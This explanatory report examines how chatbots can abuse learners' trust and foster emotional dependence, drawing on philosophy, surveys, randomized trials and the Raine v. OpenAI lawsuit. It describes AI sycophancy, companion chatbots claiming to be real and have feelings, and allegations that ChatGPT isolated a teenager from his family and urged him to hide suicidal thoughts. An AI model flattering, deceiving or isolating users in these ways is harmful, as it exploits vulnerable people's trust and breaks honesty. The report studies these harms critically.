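# Preventing abuse of trust between learners and chatbots, and emotional dependence on AI companions

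## What counts as abusing a learner's trust

Abusing a learner's trust means using their reliance on a chatbot for a purpose that is not their own and that they would reject if they saw it. This has become pressing because children and students now take both their schoolwork and their personal problems to the same chatbots. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). It found that 85% of those who use AI use it for schoolwork, and that 37% have discussed their feelings or personal problems with it.

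A company can use that reliance for its own purposes, for instance to keep people talking longer. A young user can also come to feel unable to do without a chatbot, whether or not anyone intended it. But teachers have always used warmth to keep pupils going, and a chatbot that encourages a discouraged pupil may do good, so a ban on friendliness would remove something useful. Telling the good cases from the bad requires ideas about trust that predate chatbots.

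### Trust and mere reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the moral philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they relied on his routine and not on his good will toward them. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will, which gives that person an opening to do harm. Her first definition of trust is therefore "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", and she also counts vulnerability to a mere lack of good will. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) added that "accepted" doesn't imply a deliberate choice and that the truster need never think of betrayal, which means that a seven-year-old can trust in the full sense.

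Baier then narrowed the definition to one person letting another take care of something she values, with some discretion over how to do it. Help without that discretion is not worth much, because nobody can write out in advance everything a good surgeon or plumber should do. But discretion also allows someone who acts carelessly, or against the truster's interests, to pass the result off as an honest judgement, keep the trust and do further harm. Good intentions are not a complete defence. Baier gives the example of a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple. However kind her motives, she is untrustworthy as a babysitter, because nobody entrusted her with the decoration.

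Baier thought contracts were a poor model for much of trust, since they suit adults of roughly equal power who can spell out what they are exchanging. Her main counterexample is an infant's trust in a parent, but a pupil's trust in a teacher fits nearly as well. A pupil who needs long division explained can't check whether the explanation is right. She usually has to be in class, and she entrusts the teacher with part of her own development. The teacher decides how much help to give, when to praise and when to say that the work is poor. Since the pupil can neither check the teaching nor leave, most of her protection has to come from the teacher. Teachers therefore have special duties to be honest about the pupil's work, to stay within what she and her parents have entrusted to them, and to help her become less dependent on their help.

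When a learner trusts a chatbot, that trust falls on the operator, the company or school that sets the chatbot up and offers it. One objection is that a chatbot has no will, good or ill, so a learner can only rely on it, as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. Something merely relied on can fail, but it cannot betray anyone. Philosophers can argue about whether a language model has a will, but the objection can be answered either way, because people wrote the system's instructions and decided what would count as success for the product. Baier's account explicitly allows trust in artificial persons such as firms. In her shopkeeper example, customers rely on his wish for profit and also trust him to want them unharmed, and learners can trust an operator in the same way. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models,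 similarly makes companies that build products on Claude responsible for its appropriate use on their platforms.

Few learners have an operator in mind when they use a chatbot. They talk to a character with a name and a manner, and people easily anthropomorphize machines, which means attributing human feelings, thoughts or intentions to them. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 40% of children thought it true that "AI is responsible for the things it says" and 32% thought it false. Some products encourage this mistake. *Social AI Companions*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, found that the chatbots it tested often claimed to be real and to have feelings. Baier held that trust can be unconscious, so a child may be trusting a firm she has never heard of. If anything, this adds to the firm's duties, because she cannot watch what a firm does if she does not know it is involved.

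### A working definition

Baier also proposed a test of whether a trust relationship is morally decent. It is bad to the extent that either party relies on something in the other that would weaken once the other knew about it. Gullibility and fear tend to fade when people learn that somebody is counting on them. Love and professional pride mostly do not. Together with her account of entrusting, the test yields a definition of abuse of trust with three conditions:

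- A learner relies on the system for something she values, such as understanding a subject, and leaves it some discretion.
- The operator uses that reliance for a different end, by design or by keeping a feature after finding out what it does.
- The learner would reject that use if she saw it plainly.

Suppose a chatbot tutor praises a muddled essay because praise keeps pupils in the session longer, and the operator wants long sessions. The pupil wants to write better. The praise works only while she believes it is an assessment of her essay, so telling her its real purpose would stop it from working, and the example meets all the conditions. AI researchers call this sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users instead of telling them what is accurate or useful. Models can learn it in training without anyone intending it, so the definition must also cover an operator who discovers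 the habit and leaves it in.

Suppose a tutor confidently states that the Treaty of Versailles dates from 1918. The pupil believes it and loses a mark, but the error serves nobody's purpose. It is a failure of competence, and also of care if the operator never tested the tutor on history. It would become abuse if the operator knew about the errors and advertised the tutor as dependable to sell it to schools.

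A warm tutor that encourages a pupil through a hard page of fractions, then suggests she compare answers with her classmates, does not abuse her trust. The designers are, in a sense, using her liking for it, but to serve her own goal. They could tell her exactly why they made it friendly and why it mentions her classmates, and she would have little reason to mind. The tutor would be harder to defend if it told her it had missed her over the weekend, because her affection would then rest partly on a false belief about what she was talking to.

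The condition about rejection is the weak point for children. A lonely thirteen-year-old may hear the whole truth about a flattering chatbot and not care. Baier recognized that her test assumes people have enough pride to resent being used. Without that assumption, she conceded, "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust may pass". For a child, the test has to be what she would reject if she understood the situation as an adult would, and adults will not always agree on the answer.

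Anthropic uses a similar test. Its constitution, dated January 2026, accepts forms of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The constitution makes an exception where the person has expressed a desire to improve their own abilities, or where Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence is not in their interest. This exception usually applies to learners, because signing up for a course is close to saying that they want to improve, or at least that someone else wants them to.

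Reflective endorsement concerns whether a learner would approve of her own reliance on a chatbot, which is a separate question from whether someone exploits that reliance. A student who has a chatbot write all her essays may well regret it later, though nobody has exploited her. This is cognitive offloading, which means handing to a tool the thinking that a task was meant to exercise. Another student might happily endorse her reliance on an algebra tutor without knowing that its operator uses what she confides in it for advertising. Anthropic's constitution covers much of that second case under deception, which it defines as trying to create false beliefs that people have not consented to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". This is close to Baier's test. The constitution sets out what Anthropic wants from Claude, but it isn't evidence of how Claude treats pupils,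 and it assumes an adult user by default.

### Attachment, dependence, problematic use and overtrust

Abuse is something an operator does. What happens to the user needs separate words, and writers often run them together.

Attachment is a bond in which a person seeks closeness to someone or something, draws comfort from it and suffers at its loss. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a Harvard Business School working paper, lists four markers: staying close, distress at separation, turning to the other for comfort, and gaining the confidence to go out and do things. Researchers measure the first two mainly by asking for ratings. Users of the companion app Replika rated their relationship with the chatbot as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, while ChatGPT users rated theirs below all their human relationships. Replika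 users also expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology, and expected to mourn only a pet more. De Freitas regards attachment as potentially beneficial and finds the least evidence for the last marker, confidence.

A different measure, attachment style, describes how a person relates to others in general. Psychologists usually score adults on two scales, anxiety about rejection and avoidance of intimacy. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, turned items from one such questionnaire into interview questions for seven undergraduates. Securely attached students described ChatGPT as an addition to the people they confide in, while avoidant students used it to avoid being vulnerable with a partner. The sample is too small to treat this difference as more than a hypothesis.

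Emotional dependence goes further than attachment because the person feels she needs the chatbot and is distressed when separated from it. Problematic use is excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of life, such as sleep or friendships, and it can occur even if the person feels no affection for the chatbot. Researchers usually measure both by questionnaire, as in a four-week trial of daily ChatGPT use by adults.

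The measures used for children are cruder. Common Sense Media counted three answers as signs of dependency: that a month without AI would be hard, that homework is difficult to start or finish without it, and that AI sometimes understands the child better than most people do. Of the children who used AI, 29% gave at least one of these answers, as did 52% of daily users. These percentages don't measure how many children are emotionally dependent, because the homework item is closer to cognitive offloading and many people would find a month without any useful tool hard. Only 11% agreed that AI sometimes understands them better, though the share was 25% among children who had discussed their feelings with it.

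Overtrust means relying on a system more than its accuracy or purpose warrants. A learner can overtrust a chatbot without any emotional attachment to it, as the pupil who copies down 1918 does. In the same survey, 42% of children believed that AI can tell true things from false ones. The survey counts that answer as wrong, which is a little too simple, since current models get many facts right. But a child who holds the belief without qualification has no reason to check a chatbot's answers.

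### Which systems, and how many young people

A tutoring agent, such as Khanmigo, has the stated purpose of helping someone learn. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, offers an ongoing, emotionally meaningful relationship and has no particular task. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can serve as tutor, assistant or companion, depending on the user.

These labels describe products, but people also use the products in ways the labels don't cover. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, yet 51.0% described their chatbot in words like "friend" or "romantic partner". Among the 237 who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as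 companionship, a category that also includes some role-play. Lin and Hou wrongly cite the 92.9% figure as a finding about students.

Survey figures for young people depend heavily on the question asked. The figure most writers quote, 72%, comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media report. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) covers narrower uses of chatbots, and RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) summarises a *JAMA Pediatrics* study on mental-health advice.

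| Survey | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 US teens aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | "Digital friends or characters" for personal conversation, including ChatGPT or Claude used that way; homework helpers excluded | 72% ever, 52% at least a few times a month, 13% daily |
| Pew Research Center | US teens aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | Chatbots for emotional support or advice; for casual conversation | 12%; 16% |
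| RAND | 1,009 people in the US aged 12–21, November 2025 | Chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children aged 9–17, March 2026 | AI of any kind for discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users, or about 32% of all the children |

The 72% includes anyone who has tried a companion even once. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with the general chatbots behind them, though he thought the true number would still be large. When Robb and Mann asked what teenagers used companions for, 12% of all the teenagers said emotional or mental-health support, the same share that Pew found months later with a different question. 9% said as a friend or best friend, and 8% said romantic or flirtatious interaction. Of those who had used companions, 80% spent more time with real friends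 than with companions, and 6% spent less. Trying a companion is common, and the minority who rely on one still includes a great many children.

The share of young people in the U.S. who seek mental-health advice from chatbots may be growing. It was 13.1% in an earlier RAND survey, which Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots* dates to February and March 2025, and 19.2% roughly nine months later. Of those who sought advice, 92% found it somewhat or very helpful, though the researchers caution that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter as much as the quality of the advice. And 63% had told nobody, so no parent, teacher or clinician could notice if the advice was bad.

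## Two trials of daily chatbot use, with ChatGPT and with Replika

Surveys can show how many young people confide in chatbots, but not whether daily use makes anyone lonelier or more dependent. To test that, researchers have to assign people at random to different kinds of use and follow them for weeks. In 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a trial of this kind with ChatGPT, and psychologists at Princeton University published one with the companion app Replika. Both teams recruited only adults.

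### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They enrolled 2,539 adults, and the 981 who completed the study had a mean age of 39.9. Four of the authors worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first was ordinary text-only ChatGPT. The other two spoke aloud and differed only in their instructions, which told the "engaging" voice to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and the "neutral" voice to be "formal, composed, and efficient". Participants also received one of three kinds of topic, which made nine groups. Some could talk about anything, while others got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most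 grateful for. The rest got a non-personal prompt, such as explaining inflation to a child or discussing how historical events shaped modern technology. The non-personal conversations are the closest thing in the trial to studying, although they were not part of a course.

The outcomes came from four questionnaires. Participants rated their loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4. They also reported how many relatives and friends they had seen or could confide in, which gave a socializing score from 0 to 5. Emotional dependence was the average of their ratings, from 1 to 5, of five statements such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot". Problematic use was the average of eleven answers on the same scale, covering problems such as lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down. Most people scored close to the bottom of both chatbot scales. After the first week, the average was 1.45 for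 dependence and 1.20 for problematic use.

The main analysis was a regression that predicted each person's final score from their starting score, group, age, gender and daily time with the chatbot. Each coefficient below is the difference in scale points associated with one factor when the others are equal.

| | Loneliness (1–4) | Socializing (0–5) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
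|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more daily time | +0.034 | −0.054 | +0.106 | +0.040 |
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.040 | +0.012 | −0.074 | −0.029 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.034 | +0.030 | −0.114 | −0.041 |
| Personal topics, compared with open-ended | +0.032 | −0.012 | −0.058 | −0.030 |
| Non-personal topics, compared with open-ended | +0.022 | −0.030 | +0.018 | +0.014 |

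People who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished lonelier, socialized less, and reported more dependence and more problematic use. The differences are small. For example, if a woman of average age typed about whatever she liked, scored 1.45 for dependence after the first week, and spent an average amount of time with the chatbot, the model predicts a final score of about 1.50. Spending one standard deviation more time raises the prediction by 0.106, to about 1.61. The score averages five answers, so this increase is about half of the 0.2 added by moving one answer up one step.

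Fang and colleagues converted daily time into standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's use varied, so 0.106 applies to an increase of one standard deviation, not one minute. They do not report how many minutes one standard deviation represents. The average participant spent 5.32 minutes a day with the chatbot and the heaviest user averaged 27.65, so the trial has no data on people who talk to a chatbot for three hours a night.

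### Voice, warmth and topic

At equal daily time, people who used either the neutral or the engaging voice reported less dependence than people who typed, although many people worry that a human-sounding voice will increase dependence. Users of the engaging voice reported the least. The advantage of voice was weaker with long use. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less than equally heavy text users and reported more problematic use.

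The comparison between text and voice is hard to interpret because ChatGPT was also empathetic in text. When the researchers had a language model label the chatbot's messages, it marked 47% of the text messages as empathetic, against 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the more formal, neutral voice. Comparing the two voices is a better test of warmth, since only their instructions differed. The engaging voice did not lead to more dependence than the neutral one, but people used it for longer, at 6.16 minutes a day compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text.

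Personal conversation was associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended conversation. Non-personal conversation made no clear difference to dependence on average, but it was associated with more dependence among heavy users. Each additional standard deviation of daily time added about 0.05 points more to the dependence score than it did in open-ended conversation. Non-personal conversation was also associated with more problematic use among people who already had some. By the paper's regression, someone who started at 2 on the problematic use scale would finish about 0.23 points higher after a month of non-personal conversation than after a month of open-ended conversation. For someone who started at the average of 1.2, the difference is close to zero.

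This matters for tutoring, because people could easily assume that a chatbot that sticks to the subject is safe. Fang and colleagues suggest that some heavy users may come to rely on the chatbot for decisions and problem-solving, and lose confidence in their own. Their scale, like Common Sense Media's questions for children, can't reliably distinguish this reliance from an emotional bond. One of its statements, for example, is "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available". *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) provides further evidence that existing scales are a poor fit. It found that young adults' own accounts of being dependent on AI did not closely match time spent or some existing measures of dependence.

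The paper's p-values also overstate the certainty of some of these findings. The main results table lists 981 observations, but the degrees of freedom printed beneath it, 4,896, fit a data set of about 4,900 rows, or five for each person. If the analysis counted everyone five times, its standard errors should be a little more than twice as large. With that correction, the link between daily time and dependence would still be clearly significant, as would the result about people who already had problematic use, but the steeper rise in dependence among heavy users of non-personal topics would no longer be significant.

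Two other analyses in the same paper support the same conclusion. One followed the scores week by week and allowed for repeated answers from the same person. It found no significant effect of voice or topic on any outcome, and the coefficient for time and dependence fell from 0.106 to 0.03 but remained significant. The other accounted for participants' personalities, earlier chatbot use and opinions of the chatbot. In that analysis, the engaging voice was still associated with less dependence, but personal topics no longer made a significant difference, and daily time was no longer significantly associated with loneliness. The association between time and dependence is the most reliable of the trial's main results, and the findings about topic are mostly hypotheses.

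### Why time spent is not a proven cause

The researchers assigned each participant's version and topic at random, but participants decided how long to talk. A breakup in the second week, for example, may lead someone both to talk to the chatbot for longer and to feel that she needs it. Adjusting for her starting scores doesn't account for this, because the breakup came later. The starting score for dependence is also flawed, because the researchers measured it only after a week of use.

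Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, which also complicates the comparison between voice and text. Voice users talked for longer on average, so a comparison at equal time compares a fairly ordinary voice user with an unusually keen text user, who might have scored higher on dependence whichever version they used.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness fell by about 0.02 points a week across the trial, and so did socializing, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Average dependence did not rise between the first week and the fourth. This is evidence against the idea that five minutes a day makes most people dependent, although the measurements would have missed any jump in the first few days.

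In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper from the same two institutions, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) examined who used the chatbot most during the trial. People who socialized less at the start used it slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. People who used it more also tended to socialize less by the end than they had at the start, with a correlation of −0.22. Both correlations are weak, and either could arise because people who socialize less turn to chatbots or because chatbots lead people to socialize less.

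Phang and colleagues found a clearer case of self-selection in ordinary ChatGPT use. They had a language model search conversations for emotional signs, such as users seeking support or expressing affection. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of these signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. In the trial, where the researchers decided who used voice, they found no clear evidence that voice makes people emotional. Their explanation is that people who want emotional contact choose voice.

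The same paper shows that emotional use is spread unevenly. The main part of the study covered more than 3 million conversations and followed about 6,000 people who had been among the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day. Most of them rarely or never showed most of the signs of emotional use. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over the following weeks, emotional use mostly stayed level or declined, but it kept increasing in a small group. In a separate survey with 4,076 responses, a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, and the share was only slightly larger among heavy users.

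The trial had a similar minority, the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most. They had significant increases in dependence and problematic use, and a significant drop in socializing. They had most often been assigned the engaging voice with no set topic. Companies and schools would miss these people if they looked only at the average user or pupil.

### Three weeks with Replika

Fang and colleagues studied ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, and 71.5% of their participants had never used a companion chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested the companion chatbot Replika and included a comparison group, which the ChatGPT trial lacked. They randomly assigned 183 adults aged 18 to 72 either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped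 screenshots as proof. The analysis covered the 155 who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games. Both groups did their task on more than six days a week.

Replika made no significant difference to loneliness or to scores on a social health scale, which covers friendships, family relationships and belonging. The two groups also did not differ in how much they thought their daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. These results are reassuring about large effects, but the trial could have missed small ones. Groups of this size give a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is nearly half a standard deviation, and effects in this field are often much smaller.

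The groups did differ on one measure. On days 7 and 14, the Replika users expressed a stronger wish for someone to talk to, for support and for company, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with about 1.5 among the game players. The difference had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a desire to connect with other people. But participants weren't asked whose company they wanted, so their answers could equally reflect a wish for more Replika, or a need that Replika had stirred up and not met.

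People who began with a stronger desire for connection anthropomorphized Replika more, for example by crediting it with consciousness or the ability to feel love. Those who anthropomorphized it more reported a larger effect on their dealings with family and friends. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the relationship between two things runs through a third, anthropomorphism accounted for 57% of the link between desire for connection and reported social effect. The word-game group showed no such pathway, although some members did attribute minds to their puzzles.

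People reported mostly good effects. By day 21, those who anthropomorphized Replika more also tended to rate it as more helpful to their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71. But anthropomorphism was not significantly related to scores on the separate social health scale, which asked about their actual friendships and family life. Part of this pattern may arise because people who like Replika rate it generously on every question. And because participants weren't assigned to see Replika as human, the analysis can't establish that anthropomorphism had any effect.

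Contrary to common expectations, lonelier people did not anthropomorphize Replika more, and psychologically vulnerable participants did not report larger social effects than the others. The first result suggests that wanting company matters more for anthropomorphism than feeling isolated. For the second, the researchers classed 31 participants as vulnerable, based on measures such as self-esteem and mental health conditions, and compared them with the other 47. Because both groups were small, a rare serious harm could easily be absent from them.

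Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had carried on. Of the 65 in each group who replied, 40 (62%) had kept playing word games after the study ended, and 14 (22%) had kept using Replika. The researchers conclude that the companion was less habit-forming than the games. This is a fair objection to the claim that companion chatbots hook everyone who tries them. But continuing with something doesn't mean being unable to stop, and few people regret a daily crossword habit. Six people said they were still using Replika at the follow-up, and their experience could be quite unlike the average. The participants also hadn't gone looking for a companion, and people who do may respond to one differently.

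The two trials complement each other. Guingrich and Graziano compared ten minutes a day with Replika to the same time spent on another pastime, but they tested only one version of one chatbot, on a small sample. With a sample more than six times as large, Fang and colleagues could compare voices and topics, but they cannot tell how their participants would have fared without ChatGPT. Neither team randomized the amount of use, so neither can say whether an hour a day is worse than ten minutes.

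### Evidence from taking chatbots away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of chatbot use by having 625 American ChatGPT users give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 participants to stop for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day, and blocked access to more than thirty services. Most participants had been using ChatGPT for practical purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

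The people who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey. General well-being and mood did not change significantly. Guingrich and Graziano's trial would almost certainly not have detected an effect of this size, so the two results are compatible.

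Participants' explanations suggest that practical use of AI might affect loneliness by removing reasons to talk to other people. In 7.7% of the written responses, people said they had turned to friends, family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The results may be biased, because everyone knew whether they had given up AI for a day or a fortnight, and people who expect a break from technology to do them good may report that it did. All of them had also agreed in advance to stop using AI in return for payment.

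The experiment is the best evidence here that ordinary chatbot use can cause some loneliness. It offers less support for the idea that longer daily use does more harm. People who had used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from stopping, although those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did. The experiment also did not settle whether chatbot use causes dependence, since the groups did not differ significantly in problematic use two weeks after the ban.

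The longest study of companion chatbots here is observational. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who had used the chatbot intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, to use it more for companionship and to tell it more about themselves. At the second survey, heavier social use of the chatbot was associated with less time spent with other people in person, which was in turn associated with lower well-being.

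That pattern is consistent with companions displacing friends, but the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. A person who loses touch with friends may be unhappy and turn to Character.AI for that reason. After adjusting for earlier well-being and later use, the researchers found no significant direct link between use at the start of the year and well-being at the end. The loss of nearly two-thirds of the sample adds to the uncertainty, and 108 of those who did reply had stopped using Character.AI.

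How a chatbot talks may matter as well as how long people use it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment that combined the strengths of the two 2025 trials. It assigned 1,400 US adults to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal advice over three weeks. The paper concludes that the flattery made dealing with people feel harder and less satisfying.

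Lonely people turn to chatbots, and everyday chatbot use seems to cause a little loneliness. It is still unclear whether chatbot use causes emotional dependence. Heavy users clearly report more dependence, but no experiment described here assigned people to heavy use, and people assigned to light use did not become more dependent on average. All of these findings are consistent with use and dependence reinforcing each other in a small group of people, but trials that report averages are badly suited to detecting such a group.

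### What carries over to teenagers and students

Neither of the 2025 trials included anyone under 18. Only 41 of the 981 people in the ChatGPT trial were students, and 93 were aged 18 to 25. Fang and colleagues write that older participants became more dependent, but the table behind that statement shows no significant relationship between age and dependence. It would be unwise to extend even a clear trend among adults to thirteen-year-olds.

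The trials also differ from teenagers' ordinary use of chatbots. The participants were paid adults who mostly did the few minutes a day that the researchers asked for, with an assigned chatbot and often an assigned topic. Teenagers choose their chatbot, may customize its character and can talk to it late into the night. Their friendships are also still forming, so losing an hour with friends might harm them more than it would harm a married forty-year-old. If so, the trials would underestimate the risk to teenagers. But many pupils see classmates every weekday whether they plan to or not, which could protect them from the loss of contact that Zhao and colleagues observed in adults. Trials with university students, who are closer to them in age, have sometimes found benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), for example, reports a small improvement in loneliness among students given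 a well-being app called Flourish.

Adults in the ChatGPT trial who trusted the chatbot more also reported more dependence and more problematic use. The researchers measured trust only at the end, so dependence could have produced the trust. Even so, schools could look for the same pattern in pupils, whose confidence in a tutoring agent is not by itself a good sign.

Earlier experience with AI companions was also associated with more dependence on ChatGPT. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they had 110 users of AI companions talk to a plain, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, participants had come to see it more as they saw their own companions. If teenagers behave the same way, a pupil who spends her evenings with a companion may start to treat the school's chatbot tutor as one, even if its designers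 gave it no personality.

A chatbot tutor that never mentions feelings could still affect a pupil's social life. The adults who gave up AI had mostly used it for practical tasks, and some went back to asking other people for help. A pupil who takes every question about fractions to a chatbot may get good answers but miss the conversations that would have started by asking classmates and teachers.

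## Students who came for homework help and stayed for company

The adults in those trials talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to. Teenagers usually start for a practical reason, most often schoolwork, and some later confide in the same chatbot. The best-known example is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who first used ChatGPT for homework and whose death is the subject of a lawsuit in California.

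### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam died by suicide in April 2025. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, bring claims for product liability, negligence and wrongful death against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

They allege that Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish grammar. He soon also asked it about universities, current events and the rules for new drivers. By their account, the chatbot praised his curiosity throughout and kept offering to continue the conversation. In late autumn he asked it why he felt lonely and anxious and had no happiness. ChatGPT allegedly explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings, without suggesting that he see a professional. He later told it about the deaths of his grandmother and his dog.

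His parents allege that ChatGPT then became his closest confidant and drew him away from his family. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother knew only the side he chose to show, and added, "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." They also allege that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family.

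The Raines' legal argument is mostly about design. They contend that OpenAI deliberately built GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to make people dependent on it. They point to its memory for personal details, humanlike expressions of empathy, sycophancy, tendency to prolong conversations and availability at any hour. They also allege that shortly before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI dropped a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm and instead instructed it to keep such conversations going. Whether this was abuse of trust depends on what the company intended or knew. Only evidence from inside OpenAI can establish that, because the transcripts show only how ChatGPT replied to Adam.

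OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes OpenAI as arguing that his "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to any harm. OpenAI cited its terms of use, under which users must not ask for advice about self-harm or treat the output as their only source of truth. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI also argues that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats.

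Parts of these two accounts could both be true. A boy can still prefer talking to a chatbot that has recommended professional help a hundred times. A boy who had suicidal thoughts for years could also have been harmed further by a chatbot. The terms of use are a weaker defense against the charge of abusing trust, whatever their force in court. Baier's doubts about contracts apply here, since few 16-year-olds read the terms before asking about sodium nitrate. ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* points out that OpenAI had also promoted ChatGPT for schoolwork.

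On February 3, 2026, a California judge grouped the case with 11 others against OpenAI, although the Raines opposed this, and paused all of them until a coordinating trial judge was in place (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The group later grew to 19 lawsuits, according to *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, an undated notice from Lanier Law Firm, one of the plaintiffs' firms. In October, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* on four more suits whose backers expected them to join the group. The Raines' claims therefore remain allegations as of December 2026.

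Other plaintiffs have made similar claims. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, and Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company tries to build dependency. In another lawsuit, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, a North Carolina couple allege that Google's Gemini, on school-issued laptops, led their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession".

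### Relationships that began by accident

Lawsuits bring the worst outcomes to light but cannot show how often homework help turns into companionship. Research on a Reddit community gives a broader picture, though not of students in particular. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, whose more than 27,000 members discuss romantic relationships with chatbots. They collected 1,506 of its most popular posts, grouped them by topic and used language models to classify what each post revealed about the relationship.

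In 10.2% of the posts, the relationship began while the writer was using the chatbot for something else, and in 6.5% the writer had gone looking for a companion. The other five-sixths did not say how the relationship began. The common summary that most members had not set out to form a relationship therefore holds only for the posts that gave an origin, about 61% of which described an accident. ChatGPT appeared as the partner far more often than Replika or Character.AI did, so people can form romantic attachments to a chatbot that has no romantic purpose. Writers mentioned less loneliness in 12.2% of the posts and emotional dependence in 9.5%. Because the researchers chose popular posts, the sample probably favours stories that the community liked.

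### Teenagers' own accounts

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, looked for similar accounts from teenagers. They searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for words suggesting attachment, distress or overuse. A language model then estimated which posts came from people aged 13 to 17, using clues such as a stated age or a mention of teachers and exams. The researchers sorted the final data, 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, into 53 topics and seven broader themes.

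Nobody checked the writers' ages. In a test on 1,000 posts, the model was correct about 95% of the time when it labelled a post as written by a teenager, but it missed about a quarter of teenagers' posts. The search was also designed to favour posts about problems, so the study can describe how overreliance feels but not how common it is.

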